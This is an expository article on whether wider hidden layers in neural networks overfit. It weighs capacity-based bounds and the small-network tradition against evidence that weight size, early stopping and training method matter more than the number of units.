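# Do wider hidden layers fit better without overfitting? Network size and Occam's razor

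## Hidden layers, overfitting and what counts as a good fit

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer sets by working through examples. A network might take the size and age of a house as input and give a price as output. Between the input and the output is at least one hidden layer, a row of units that each do a small calculation. The number of units in that row is the layer's width. The person building the network has to choose the width, and the data do not directly give the right one.

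For decades the standard advice was to use the smallest network that fits the data, because people expected extra units to fit the accidents of the particular sample. Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer the simpler account when other things are equal, also supported this advice. But in many experiments since then, networks with far more weights than data points have often predicted new data as well as small ones, or better. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly a result of people using words such as "overfit" and "simple" in more than one sense.

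### The network and its weights

The plainest case has one hidden layer and one output. With m hidden units and an input x made up of d numbers, the network computes

f(x) = a₁ s(w₁·x + b₁) + a₂ s(w₂·x + b₂) + … + aₘ s(wₘ·x + bₘ) + c

Each unit multiplies the d inputs by its own d weights, adds the products and an offset b, and passes the result through a fixed curve s. This curve is commonly the S-shaped tanh or the rectified linear function, which is zero for negative values and rises in a straight line for positive ones. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units' results plus a constant c. With a single input and the tanh curve, each of the m units contributes one smooth step, and its input weight, offset and output weight together set the step's position, steepness and height.

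Each hidden unit has d input weights, one offset and one output weight, so a network with m hidden units and a constant c has m(d + 2) + 1 weights, counting the offsets and c. With one input, 10 units have 31 weights and 50 units have 151. With ten inputs, they have 121 and 601. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) gives the count for a network with K outputs as (d + 1)m + (m + 1)K, which is the same when K is 1.

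With enough units, a network of this form can approximate any reasonable function as closely as one likes. This result was already familiar when Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat reviewed the subject for neural network researchers in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (1992). A wide layer is therefore usually flexible enough, and the traditional worry is that it is so flexible that it overfits.

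### Errors, noise and exact fits

Suppose each observation is y = g(x) + ε, where g is the true function and ε is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². The training error is the average squared difference between y and f(x) over the n points used to set the weights. The test error is the same average over new points from the same source. A finite test set only estimates the long-run error. In *Mathematics of Data Science*, Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) warn that conflating the two can hide noise in the test set and the effects of reusing data. Reuse is a risk when comparing widths, because someone who tries twenty widths and reports the lowest test error has in effect used the test set for fitting. In *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for particle physicists, Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025) give the usual remedy, which is to make such choices on a third set, the validation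 set.

For any one trained network, the expected test error splits in two:

expected test error = σ² + average of (g(x) − f(x))²

Changing the width cannot remove the first term. The second term is the squared distance between the fitted curve and the true function g, and the unsquared distance is the fitting precision. Computing it requires knowing g, so it appears mostly in experiments on artificial data. For instance, Zhao (2017), in *A General Theory for Training Learning Machine*, drew training points from known curves such as sin(x) and measured how far the fitted curves lay from them.

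Distance from the true curve and test error can give very different impressions of the same networks. Suppose the noise has standard deviation 0.2, so σ² is 0.04, and two networks have root-mean-square errors of 0.05 and 0.02 relative to the true curve. The second network fits two and a half times more closely, but the test errors, which include the noise variance, are 0.0425 and 0.0404. A small test set would not reveal this difference of about 5%.

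Training error has no such floor, and a training error below the noise level is weaker evidence of overfitting than it seems. *Physics-constrained neural search for model discrimination and complexity reduction in seed imbibition* (2026), a study of how seeds take up water, gives an example. Networks with six hidden units had a root-mean-square error of 0.128 g on the training weighings and 0.142 g on the test weighings. The training error was slightly below the scatter of a single weighing, about 0.13 g. But the exact mean of the training weighings would have had an even lower training error, about 0.11 g, because each weighing is included in the mean it is compared with.

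Interpolation is the extreme case, when the training error reaches zero and the curve passes through every training point, noise included. The interpolation threshold is the smallest network size at which training achieves this. As a rule of thumb, the number of weights at the threshold equals the number of data points times the number of outputs. When Belkin and colleagues trained networks on 4,000 images of handwritten digits, with 784 input pixels and ten outputs, the threshold appeared at 40,000 weights, or roughly 50 hidden units. A network with more weights than training points is over-parameterised. With 100 points and a single input, a network has 100 weights at 33 hidden units, so by this rule a layer of 10 is below the threshold and a layer of 50 is well above it. The rule is only rough, since training can stall before it finds an exact fit, even when one exists.

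The effect of an exact fit on predictions varies a great deal. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) distinguishes benign cases, where predictions remain excellent, from tempered ones, where the curve is about right but noise clearly makes predictions worse, and catastrophic ones, where the curve passes through every training point but is wrong everywhere else.

### Two meanings of overfitting

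One definition of overfitting, used by Duarte and colleagues, is that a network's test error is much larger than its training error. The gap is easy to compute, but there is no agreed size at which it counts as overfitting, which is a central complaint of *Machine Learning Students Overfit to Overfitting* (2022).

In the other sense, a network overfits when some rival with a higher training error predicts new data better. Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, sets out both senses, and they can give different answers for the same pair of networks. In an invented example, a 10-unit network has a training error of 0.050 and a test error of 0.055, and a 50-unit network has 0 and 0.048. The wide network overfits badly and the narrow one hardly at all if judged by the gap between training and test error, but the wide network is the one to use because it predicts new data better. *Dive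 into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook that defines overfitting by the gap, accordingly says that it "is not always a bad thing", because the best predictors often do far better on their training data than on new data.

Belkin and colleagues quote a textbook sentence that mixes the two senses of overfitting. According to the textbook, any model that fits its training data perfectly is overfit, and such models usually predict new data badly. The first half is close to a definition if overfitting means the gap between training and test error. The second half is an empirical claim, and it is disputed. Only the second sense matters for choosing a width, so from here on "overfitting" means generalising worse than some alternative, such as a smaller network or the same network after less training.

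### Bias, variance and noise

The classic argument about width rests on a piece of algebra that Geman and colleagues brought to the attention of neural network researchers. Fix an input x. Imagine drawing many training sets of the same size and training a network on each, and write f̄(x) for the average of all their predictions at x. For a new observation y at that input,

y − f(x) = ε + (g(x) − f̄(x)) + (f̄(x) − f(x))

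Now square both sides and average over the training sets and over the new noise. The cross terms vanish. The noise ε has mean zero and has nothing to do with the training sets, the last bracket averages to zero by the definition of f̄, and the middle bracket is a fixed number. What remains is

expected squared error = σ² + (g(x) − f̄(x))² + average of (f(x) − f̄(x))²

The first term is the noise. The second is the squared bias, the error that would remain after averaging the fits over every possible training set. The third is the variance, the error that comes from the fit changing from one training set to the next. This simple sum holds only for squared error, and not, for example, for a classifier's error rate.

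Two extreme methods illustrate bias and variance. One ignores the data and always predicts the same preselected curve, which gives zero variance and, unless the guess was lucky, a large bias. The other connects the data points, so at the training inputs it has no bias, but its variance equals that of the noise. With a noise standard deviation of 0.2, the expected squared error for a fresh observation at one of those inputs is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, twice the minimum. Every exact fit has this same expected error at the training inputs, whatever the network's width, so networks past the interpolation threshold can differ only in what their curves do between the points.

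Neural networks have a further source of variance, because training starts from random weights. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, split the variance into two parts. One is the variance among networks trained on the same data from different random starts, averaged over training sets. The other is the variance across training sets of the prediction averaged over random starts. The first can be tiny when the second is not, so agreement among networks trained on the same data is no evidence that they are right. Zhao fitted 100 noisy points with networks from different random starts and got curves that almost coincided, but both plotted curves lay visibly away from the true function.

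The traditional view is that widening a hidden layer raises the variance. A network with one hidden unit can produce few shapes, so its bias is likely to be large. Adding units lowers the bias but, on this view, makes the fit depend increasingly on the particular sample. Geman and colleagues summarized their experiments on handwritten digits this way: "bias falls and variance increases with the number of hidden units". However, the variance they measured dipped in the widest networks they tried (up to 24 units), which they attributed to incomplete convergence and to stopping the training early. Neal stresses that although the error is a sum of bias and variance terms, the algebra does not imply that one must rise when the other falls.

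### How training sets the weights

Gradient descent starts from small random weights and repeats a single step. It works out how the training error would change with a small change in each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error:

new weight = old weight − η × slope of the training error

The step size η is small; Geman and colleagues used 0.1, with starting weights between −0.1 and 0.1. The stochastic version estimates the slope from a few randomly chosen points at each step. When there are more weights than points, many settings of the weights give zero training error, and the starting point and the step rule determine which one training reaches. Geman and colleagues noted that the same thing happens with a polynomial whose degree is higher than the number of points.

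Weight decay adds a penalty to the training error equal to a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights. Each training step therefore also shrinks every weight by a small fraction, though the gradient of the training error can offset this. Bandeira and colleagues derive an exact formula for the effect in linear models, where statisticians call the method ridge regression. Along each independent direction in the data, the penalty multiplies the ordinary least-squares estimate by s²/(s² + λ), where s measures how strongly the inputs vary in that direction. With λ = 1, a direction with s² = 10 keeps 91% of its estimate and one with s² = 0.1 keeps 9%. The penalty mostly suppresses the parts of the estimate that the data barely determine, which adds some bias but reduces variance.

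Early stopping means ending gradient descent before the training error reaches its minimum, usually at the step where the error on a validation set was lowest. In Geman and colleagues' network with four hidden units, the total error was lowest after about 100 iterations and then rose, while the fit to the training data kept improving. So even a small network can overfit if it trains for too long. The harm is sometimes slight. In the seed study, the six-unit networks predicted best after 500 iterations, and going on to 20,000 raised the test error by an average of 4 mg, or about 3%. The standard deviation of that change across the twelve ways of splitting the data was 6 mg.

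### The question

To see how the width m affects the test error, we can plot the error against m, keeping the source of the data, the number of points and the training recipe constant and averaging over training sets and random starts. The traditional view is that this curve is U-shaped, with the error falling while bias dominates and rising once variance takes over. In later experiments, some curves keep falling or level off, while others fall, peak near the interpolation threshold and fall again, a shape that Belkin and colleagues named double descent.

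A plot of test error against width depends on the training recipe as well as the width, and the recipe is hard to hold constant. For each width, Geman and colleagues chose the number of iterations that gave the lowest total error. Neal and colleagues generally trained without weight decay and continued long after the networks had fitted every training example. In one of their experiments, on 100 handwritten digits, the bias fell steadily with width when they tuned the step size separately for each network, but not when all the networks shared one step size.

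"Simple" is also ambiguous. It may describe the network, the class of functions that a network of that size can express, or the one function that training produces. People who invoke Occam's razor disagree about which of these the razor should apply to.

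## The case for the smallest network that fits

The case for small networks applies Occam's razor to the class of functions that a network of a given size can express. If the class is small, none of its functions is likely to match a long list of examples by luck, so one that does match has probably captured something about their source. A large enough class contains a match for any list, so finding one is no evidence that it has captured anything about the source. The argument depends on the number of candidate functions relative to the number of examples that could have ruled them out, not on the world being simple.

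### Counting the candidates

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth turned this idea into a theorem in *Occam's razor* (1987), proving that a method learns successfully if it can efficiently find a nearly smallest rule that agrees with its observations. The core of the proof is a counting argument. Let H be a finite class of |H| classifiers, functions that give each input one of two labels. Suppose we fix H before seeing any data, draw n examples independently from one source, and have no noise in the labels.

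Call a classifier bad if its error rate on new examples is above e. A particular bad classifier gets one random example right with probability below 1 − e, and all n right with probability below (1 − e)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−en). There are at most |H| bad classifiers, so the probability that any of them fits all n examples is at most |H| exp(−en). To keep this below some small number δ, we need

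n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / e

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every classifier in H that fits the data has an error rate of e or less. This holds no matter how training found the classifier.

The two single-input networks from the previous section have 10 hidden units (31 weights) and 50 hidden units (151 weights). If the sign of the output gives the label and each weight is stored in 8 bits, the narrow network has 2²⁴⁸ possible settings, so ln|H| is at most 171.9. For an error rate of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound requires (171.9 + 3.0)/0.1, or about 1,750 examples. The wide network has 2¹²⁰⁸ settings and requires about 8,400. Each extra weight adds 55 examples, and each extra hidden unit adds 166. Raising the confidence by lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 adds only 39.

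With 2,000 examples, a perfect fit guarantees an error rate below 9% for the narrow network but only below 42% for the wide one, little better than the 50% expected from random guessing.

The theorem requires a class chosen in advance, whereas the standard advice is to try several sizes and keep the smallest that fits. Someone who plans to try every width from 1 to 50 can correct for this by allotting a fiftieth of δ to each. This replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(50/δ), which again raises the number of examples needed by 39, and the guarantees then hold for all 50 widths at once. The guarantee depends on the width at which the search stops, so the smallest network that fits has the strongest guarantee. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes the general version, structural risk minimisation, which picks the function with the lowest sum of training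 error and a penalty for the capacity of its class.

The bound can also be read as a statement about compression. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) argues that learning is feasible if we can efficiently find an explanation sufficiently more compact than the data. In the example, 248 bits of weights account for 1,750 one-bit labels, so the explanation is about a seventh as long as the list of labels. A network with 1,750 bits of weights might simply store the labels. Finding the shortest explanation is often computationally intractable, so the theorem requires only a nearly shortest one.

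*The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* points out that these results assume noiseless and independent samples. The argument still works with noisy labels, but it requires more examples. The guarantee becomes that training and test error differ by at most e for every classifier in the class, and a similar counting argument gives n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(2/δ))/(2e²). The two networks then need about 8,800 and 42,000 examples.

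### Weights of unlimited precision

If a weight can take any real value, the class is infinite and the count above is useless. But we can distinguish two classifiers using n examples only if they label at least one example differently, and there are at most 2ⁿ ways to label the examples. The relevant count is therefore the number of these labelings the class can produce.

A class shatters a set of points if its members can give those points every possible pattern of labels. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Blumer and colleagues illustrate it with intervals on a line, where points inside the interval get one label and points outside get the other. Intervals can give two points all four patterns, but no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2.

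A network with one input and m hidden threshold units, each of which jumps from one value to another at a single point, outputs a staircase with at most m steps. By placing a step between each pair of neighbours, it can label m + 1 points in any pattern, but m + 2 points with alternating labels would need m + 1 steps. Its VC dimension is therefore m + 1, or 11 for 10 units and 51 for 50.

If the VC dimension V is finite, any method that always returns a member of the class that fits the examples will reach an error rate of e with probability 1 − δ, as Blumer and colleagues proved, once n is at least the larger of

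(4/e) log₂(2/δ) and (8V/e) log₂(13/e)

For the two threshold networks, with the same e and δ as before, this comes to about 6,200 and 28,700 examples. The constants are larger than in the finite case, but the ratio between the two sample sizes is almost the same. If V is infinite, no sample size guarantees success for every source of data.

Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, applied this theory to networks of threshold units with any number of inputs and layers. Let N be the number of units, counting the output, and W the number of weights. A single unit with k inputs has VC dimension k + 1, which limits the patterns it can produce on n points. Multiplying the limits for all the units shows the whole network can produce at most (2.718Nn/W)^W patterns. This bound grows as a power of n, while the number of possible patterns doubles with each new point,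 so beyond some n the network cannot produce them all. Solving for that n shows the VC dimension is below 2W log₂(2.718N).

This bound can be very loose. For the one-input networks it gives 304 and about 2,150, against true values of 11 and 51.

Baum and Haussler then derived a sample size. Suppose that a network classifies at least a fraction 1 − e/2 of its n training examples correctly, and that

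n ≥ (32W/e) ln(32N/e)

Then it will classify a fraction 1 − e of new examples correctly, with probability at least 1 − 8 exp(−1.5W). Unlike the simple Occam bound, this bound allows some training errors and noisy labels. But with e = 0.1 it requires about 81,000 examples for the 10-unit network and 469,000 for the 50-unit one. Baum and Haussler thought the constant 32 was certainly too high and that the true values were probably nearer 1.

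They also proved a lower bound on the number of examples needed. A network with one hidden layer of k threshold units and d inputs has a VC dimension of at least d times k (for even k), which for large networks is close to the number of weights, W. It follows that any learning method that uses fewer than some constant times W/e examples will, on some sources of data, have at least a 1% chance of ending with an error rate above e, even though a perfect setting of the weights exists.

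Without the constants and the logarithm, both results suggest that a network needs about W/e examples. For 90% accuracy, that is ten examples per weight. Bernard Widrow, an engineer who had worked on neural networks since around 1960, had already proposed this rule, and Baum and Haussler remarked that it seemed to work fairly well in practice. It gives 310 examples for the 10-unit network and 1,510 for the 50-unit one. With 100 points and a single input, the rule allows ten weights, which means three hidden units. With the same 100 points and ten inputs, even one hidden unit requires 13 weights, so the rule would allow no hidden layer.

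### The statistical version

Another argument for keeping networks small is based on variance. Geman and colleagues tested it on artificial data where they knew the true answer. Each input was a point in a rectangle, and a sine curve divided the two classes. They drew 100 training sets of 100 points, trained networks with up to 15 hidden units on each set, and measured the bias and variance directly.

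When the sine curve determined the labels exactly, the network with 15 hidden units did best. When each point was first moved a random distance, up to a third of the rectangle's height, before being labeled, the network with a single hidden unit did best. One hidden unit can only draw a straight boundary, so this network could not follow the curve, but the larger networks added more error through variance than their flexibility removed. With five hidden units, the variance was about 0.13 and the squared bias 0.05.

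The same thing happened with a quite different method, which averages the labels of the nearest training points. Two or three neighbours were best without noise, and eight or nine were best with it. Averaging over more neighbours has the same effect as using fewer hidden units, because both give up detail for stability. The strongest statistical argument for a small network is that, with noisy data and a limited sample, a model that cannot represent the truth may still predict better than one that can.

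The experiment covers only part of the range of widths in dispute. Its largest network had 61 weights for 100 points, so none was over-parameterised. The experiments on handwritten digits did include over-parameterised networks. With 200 training images, 256 pixels and ten outputs, the rule of thumb puts the interpolation threshold at seven or eight hidden units, well below the widest networks tested. But training was stopped early, so these networks did not fit the training data exactly.

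### Removing weights and charging for them

In practice nobody knows the right size beforehand. One solution is to start with a large network and remove the unnecessary parts. Baum and Haussler showed that, in their framework, this requires surprisingly few extra examples. If training leaves only some of the connections with non-zero weights, their bound depends on the number that remain and only logarithmically on the original size. For example, if we start with the 50-unit network and end up with the weights of a 10-unit one, we need about 127,000 examples, compared with 81,000 if we had known the right size from the start and 469,000 if we had kept all 50 units.

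Optimal Brain Damage, which Yann LeCun, John Denker and Sara Solla devised at Bell Labs in 1989, is a way to choose which weights to remove. The obvious choice is the smallest weights, but a small weight can matter a great deal. At the end of training the slope of the training error is close to zero, so the effect of deleting a weight w depends mainly on the curvature h, the second derivative of the error with respect to that weight:

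increase in training error ≈ ½ h w²

Deleting a weight of 2 with curvature 0.001 would add 0.002 to the error, while deleting a weight of 0.1 with curvature 1 would add 0.005, so the larger weight should be deleted first. The method deletes the weights with the lowest values of ½hw², retrains the network and repeats. It doesn't account for interactions between weights, so deleting two weights that compensate for each other can increase the error more than the formula predicts.

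Weight elimination, which Andreas Weigend, David Rumelhart and Bernardo Huberman developed around 1990, does the removal during training. It adds a penalty to the training error:

λ × sum over all weights of (w/w₀)² / (1 + (w/w₀)²)

Here w₀ sets the scale of a "large" weight. A weight of 0.1w₀ adds about 0.01 to the sum, a weight of 3w₀ adds 0.9, and no weight can add more than 1, so the sum is roughly the number of large weights. Under ordinary weight decay, a weight ten times larger adds a hundred times more to the penalty, which favours many medium-sized weights over a few large ones.

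A third approach is to train networks of several sizes and add a penalty for each weight when comparing them. Linear regression shows why this makes sense. Suppose a model with W weights can represent the true function and is fitted to n points with noise variance σ². Its expected training error is σ²(1 − W/n), and its expected error on fresh observations at the same inputs is σ²(1 + W/n). With 100 points, a noise variance of 0.04 and 31 weights, these are 0.028 and 0.052. Each unnecessary weight lowers the expected training error by σ²/n and raises the expected test error by the same amount, so the gap between them grows by 2σ²/n, which the penalty can correct.

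Hirotugu Akaike's information criterion, from the early 1970s, corrects for this by choosing the model with the lowest value of

n ln(training error) + 2W

The Bayesian information criterion adds a penalty of ln n per weight, where n is the number of training points, while Akaike's criterion adds 2. With 100 points, going from 5 hidden units to 10 adds 15 weights. The larger network scores better under Akaike's criterion only if it cuts the training error by at least 26%, and under the Bayesian criterion only if it cuts the error by at least 50%. Neither criterion helps beyond the interpolation threshold, because the logarithm of a zero training error is minus infinity, which outweighs any penalty.

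### What a worst-case guarantee leaves open

The theorems of Blumer and colleagues and of Baum and Haussler hold for every possible source of data because they account for every function in the class, including those that training would never produce. Suppose we enlarge H a million-fold by adding classifiers that the training method never returns. The Occam bound rises by 138 examples, but the trained network and its predictions stay the same.

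The lower bound has a similar limitation. It shows that, with too few examples, every method fails on some source of data, but that source may look nothing like the problem at hand. So a guarantee that covers all problems requires a small class, but a large class may still do well on a given problem if training tends to pick functions that suit that problem. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that a training method may reach only part of the class, which would make the class's effective capacity smaller than its nominal capacity. Peter Bartlett proved a bound that depends on the size of the weights instead of their number.

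In many applications the guarantees are also too weak to help choose a network. With 100 examples, the Occam bound on the error rate is 1.75 for the 31-weight network and 8.4 for the 151-weight network. Both are uninformative, because an error rate can never exceed 1. Someone who prefers the smaller network for 100 points is therefore extrapolating from the theorem. The preference is still reasonable if nothing is known about which functions the training method tends to produce, since the size of the class is then the only thing left to control.

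### Networks that grow more slowly than the data

As the sample size n grows, a network must widen to remove its bias, but slowly enough for its variance to vanish too. Kim, Sun and Liang (2026) prove a modern version of this old principle in *Sublinearly Structured Deep Neural Networks Achieve Feature Learning Consistency for Compositional Functions*. They require the number of inputs, the number of outputs and the total number of hidden units to each grow more slowly than n, and they call such networks sublinear.

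The proof adds a little random noise inside each hidden unit. This turns the network into a chain of simple regressions, one for each unit, each with fewer predictors than data points. As n grows, the noisy network's fit to the data becomes indistinguishable from the original's, so results about the regressions carry over to the original network. The theorems cover functions built from pieces that each depend on a few variables, and they assume that training finds the best fit and that the ideal network is essentially unique.

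Kim and colleagues first show that the network's features, the main directions to which each layer's weights respond, converge to the right ones. Accurate predictions require a further condition, because small errors in one layer can grow in the next. If the hidden units' outputs vary in only a few directions, wide layers need not do harm. If the outputs use all the available dimensions, the total width has to grow more slowly than the square root of n, the number of examples, so the number of weights grows more slowly than n. In this worst case, the traditional requirement of more examples than weights still applies.

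Outside the worst case, a network whose number of units grows sublinearly with the number of data points, n, may still have far more than n weights. For example, two neighbouring layers with n^0.6 units each have n^1.2 connections between them. With one hidden layer, the number of weights is roughly the width times the number of inputs, so it can exceed n only if there are many inputs. The modern version therefore limits units rather than weights, unlike Baum and Haussler's rule.

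In one experiment, Kim and colleagues generated data from a network with 20 inputs and two hidden layers of five units. With 500 training points, a network of the same shape (141 weights) had a test error of 0.05, one with two layers of ten units had 0.08, and one with two layers of 1,000 units (just over a million weights) had 0.21. With 50,000 points, all three had a test error of 0.01, the same as their training error. The largest network still had 20 weights per data point, but its layers were now narrow compared with the number of points. These results favor the small network when data are scarce and the true function is itself a small network.

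They also ran a regression test with one hidden layer of 2 to 256,000 units, using 500 training points, five inputs and noise with a variance of 1. The training error was close to zero from about 100 units on. Below 500 units, multiplying the step size by factors between 2/3 and 3/2 hardly changed the test error, but above 500 units the test error was noticeably more sensitive to these changes. They also lowered the basic step size from 0.005 for networks of up to 10,000 units to 0.0001 for those above 70,000, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width.

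For widths up to 1,000 on the same task, they report the following mean squared errors, averaged over five runs:

| Hidden units per layer | One layer, training | One layer, test | Two layers, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.80 | 10.82 | 13.56 |
| 16 | 2.02 | 3.75 | 3.43 |
| 50 | 0.57 | 4.13 | 3.78 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 4.95 | 3.21 |
| 175 | 0.00 | 5.00 | 2.97 |
| 300 | 0.00 | 4.10 | 3.07 |
| 500 | 0.00 | 3.56 | 3.22 |
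| 1,000 | 0.00 | 3.32 | 3.17 |

With one hidden layer, the widest network has the lowest test error. The error rises between 16 and 175 units, as the traditional view predicts, but then falls. The errors at 16 units (3.75) and 1,000 units (3.32) are close to a tie, since they differ by less than the standard deviation across runs, which is about 0.5. This comparison includes no widths between 2 and 16. In a separate run that stopped at 150 units, the best width was 8, with a test error of 2.3, compared with 6.3 at 150. Kim and colleagues' claim that sublinear networks match or beat wide ones is based mainly on deeper networks. With two layers, the lowest error came at 175 units.

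A further test used 4,000 images of handwritten digits and one hidden layer. The test error fell for the second time between 50 and 1,000 units, where the networks still had fewer units than there were images but had up to about 200 weights per image. It rose again at larger widths, which seemed to support limiting the number of units. But Kim and colleagues had trained the networks of more than 2,000 units with a step size of 0.001 instead of 0.01. Using the larger step for a 5,000-unit network cut its test loss from 0.523 to 0.048, while 25 times as much training with the smaller step only cut it to 0.497.

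## The case that weight size and training matter more than the number of units

Since about 1990, some researchers have argued that how training sets the weights usually matters more than how many weights there are. In Kim and colleagues' 5,000-unit network, for example, the step size mattered more than the number of weights. Training starts from small weights and takes a limited number of small steps, so it reaches only some of the functions the network could compute. If the weights stay small, or training stops in time, extra units should do little harm.

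Gale Martin and James Pittman provided early evidence by training networks to read digits scanned from bank cheques and letters written with a stylus. With a large training set, they typically got error rates of 4–5%, or 1–2% if the network could leave a tenth of the characters unclassified. In *Recognizing Hand-Printed Letters and Digits* (1989), they doubted that capacity estimates were relevant to networks trained with backpropagation, the standard way of computing the slopes for gradient descent. In *Overfitting in Neural Nets*, Caruana, Lawrence and Giles (2000) quote Martin and Pittman's 1991 article: "We find only marginal and inconsistent indications that constraining net capacity improves generalization".

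### Fitting 21 points with 50 units

Caruana and colleagues computed sin(x/3) at x = 0, 1, 2, …, 20 and added a random number between −0.25 and 0.25 to each value. They fitted polynomials of order 2 to 20 to the 21 points. The polynomial of order 2 was too inflexible, while the one of order 10 fitted well. The one of order 20 followed the training points closely but was badly wrong between them.

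They trained networks with one hidden layer on the same points. Each network got 100,000 updates, enough to complete the training, with a step size that fell steadily from 0.5 to zero. One hidden unit (4 weights) was too few, but 2 units (7 weights), 10 units (31 weights) and 50 units (151 weights) all gave a good fit, even though the largest network had seven weights for every data point. The evidence is a set of plotted curves for one small data set, and the paper reports no test errors.

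The polynomial does so much worse because it amplifies noise between the data points. An order-20 polynomial has 21 coefficients, so it can pass through all 21 points exactly. Halfway between the first two points, its value is then a weighted sum of the 21 observations, in which the middle observation has a weight of about 1,200. Noise of 0.1 at x = 10 therefore moves the curve by about 120 at x = 0.5.

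A tanh network with small weights cannot do this. The slope of the tanh curve is never more than 1, so the slope of the network's output is at most

|a₁w₁| + |a₂w₂| + … + |aₘwₘ|

If this sum is 2, the curve can't change by more than 2 between neighbouring points, however many units the network has. Neighbouring observations here differ by at most about 0.83 (0.33 from the sine curve and 0.5 from the noise), so a curve can fit them all exactly without steep slopes or large swings.

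In *Lessons in Neural Network Training*, Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi (1997) repeated the experiment with only the six points from x = 0 to x = 5 and saw overfitting with three hidden units. That network has 10 weights for 6 points, a much lower ratio than the original experiment's 151 weights for 21 points. So the number of weights per data point did not predict which network would overfit.

### A different training method on the same network

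A polynomial's order applies to the whole curve, but a curve may need more flexibility in some places than in others. Caruana and colleagues compared polynomials and neural networks on a function that makes half a wave over the first half of its range and three half-waves over the second. They put 5 noisy points in the slow half and 15 in the fast one. An order-6 polynomial fitted the slow half well but was too stiff for the fast half. Order 10 did better on the fast half but overfitted the slow one, and no order did well on both. Networks trained by gradient descent fitted both halves once they were large enough, and even 100 units (301 weights for 20 points) caused no significant overfitting.

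They then trained networks on the same data with conjugate gradient, a faster method that uses the curvature of the training error. Over ten trials at each of several sizes, it reached a lower training error but overfitted significantly. Networks large enough to fit the fast half often overfitted the slow half, and even the best-sized network was prone to this. Conjugate gradient also typically left larger weights than gradient descent did.

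This comparison is strong evidence against judging a network by its size alone, because both methods searched the same class of functions. It also means that the reassuring results with 50 and 100 units apply only to a particular training method. Gradient descent did better here partly because it was worse at minimising the training error.

### Early stopping as a substitute for a smaller network

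Caruana and colleagues also compared network sizes on seven larger problems. These were NETtalk (pronouncing English text), two parity problems (deciding whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd), controlling a robot arm, two problems based on a robot's sonar readings (Base 1 and Base 2), and steering a car from camera images (ALVINN). They used 100 to 1,000 training points, depending on the problem, and one hidden layer of 2 to 800 units, which gave the networks about 500 to 100,000 weights. They judged each network with early stopping, but usually kept training well past the best point to see the whole curve.

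The largest networks predicted worse than smaller ones on only three of the seven problems (Base 1, Base 2 and ALVINN). Even there, the difference was so small that it took many trials to confirm statistically. Making a network slightly too small tended to hurt more than making it far too large. On NETtalk, some small networks also got considerably worse when trained too long.

To find out why spare units did so little harm, Caruana and colleagues examined what a large network computes as it trains. They trained networks of 10, 25, 50, 100, 200 and 400 units on NETtalk and saved each one when it predicted best. Then they trained an 800-unit network and, after every pass through the data, measured the squared difference between its predictions and those of each saved network. The large network came closest to the 10-unit network first, then to the 25-unit one, then to the 50-unit one, and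 so on, before moving away from them all. At these closest points, the squared difference was about 200 to 400, compared with about 1,600 between the networks' predictions and the correct answers.

Stopping the 800-unit network early gives roughly the same function as training a smaller network. Caruana and colleagues explain this by the size of the weights. The weights start small and need many updates to become large. With small weights, a tanh unit acts almost linearly, so the network computes simple functions early in training and more complicated ones later.

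In a linear model we can calculate the effect of early stopping exactly. Suppose that all weights start at zero and that gradient descent with step size η reduces half the sum of squared errors. After t steps, the estimate along each independent direction in the data has reached a fraction

1 − (1 − ηs²)ᵗ

of its least-squares value, where s measures how strongly the inputs vary in that direction. With η = 0.05, a direction with s² = 10 reaches 99.9% of that value in ten steps, while one with s² = 0.1 reaches only 5%. After 1,000 steps, the weak direction has reached 99% too. Weight decay with λ = 1 leaves 91% and 9% in the same two directions, so ten steps of training have a similar effect. Extra weights that add only weak directions hardly change the prediction if training stops early.

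In practice, it is hard to know when to stop training. Caruana and colleagues used a large test set to choose the best stopping point for each saved NETtalk network. Someone with 100 data points has to take the validation set from them, which leaves fewer for training and gives a less reliable estimate of when to stop.

### Bartlett's bound on the size of the weights

Peter Bartlett (1997), in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, proved a theorem that supports this view. He considered a network that outputs a real number, whose sign gives the label, −1 or 1. A training example is "distinctly correct" if the output has the right sign and is at least a margin γ from zero. If the average squared error on the training set is E, at most a fraction E/(1 − γ)² of the examples are not distinctly correct. For example, with E = 0.05 and γ = 0.5, at least 80% are distinctly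 correct.

Suppose that the weights going into each unit have magnitudes that add up to at most A, and that the inputs are bounded. Let d be the number of inputs, n the number of training examples and ℓ the number of layers of units, counting the output. For a fixed margin, and leaving out some logarithmic factors, the theorem states that with high probability

error rate on new examples ≤ fraction of training examples not distinctly correct + (cA)^(ℓ(ℓ+1)/2) × √(log d / n)

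where c is a constant. The number of hidden units does not appear. With one hidden layer, ℓ is 2 and the exponent is 3. Doubling A then makes the last term eight times larger, and it takes 64 times as many examples to undo this. Doubling the width without changing A has no effect on the bound.

The proof replaces the VC dimension with the fat-shattering dimension, which ignores small variations in the output. Under this measure, a set of points is shattered only if the network's output can be made at least γ above or below a reference level at each point, in every combination. Networks with bounded weights and no limit on the number of units can have an infinite VC dimension, but their fat-shattering dimension is finite for every positive γ.

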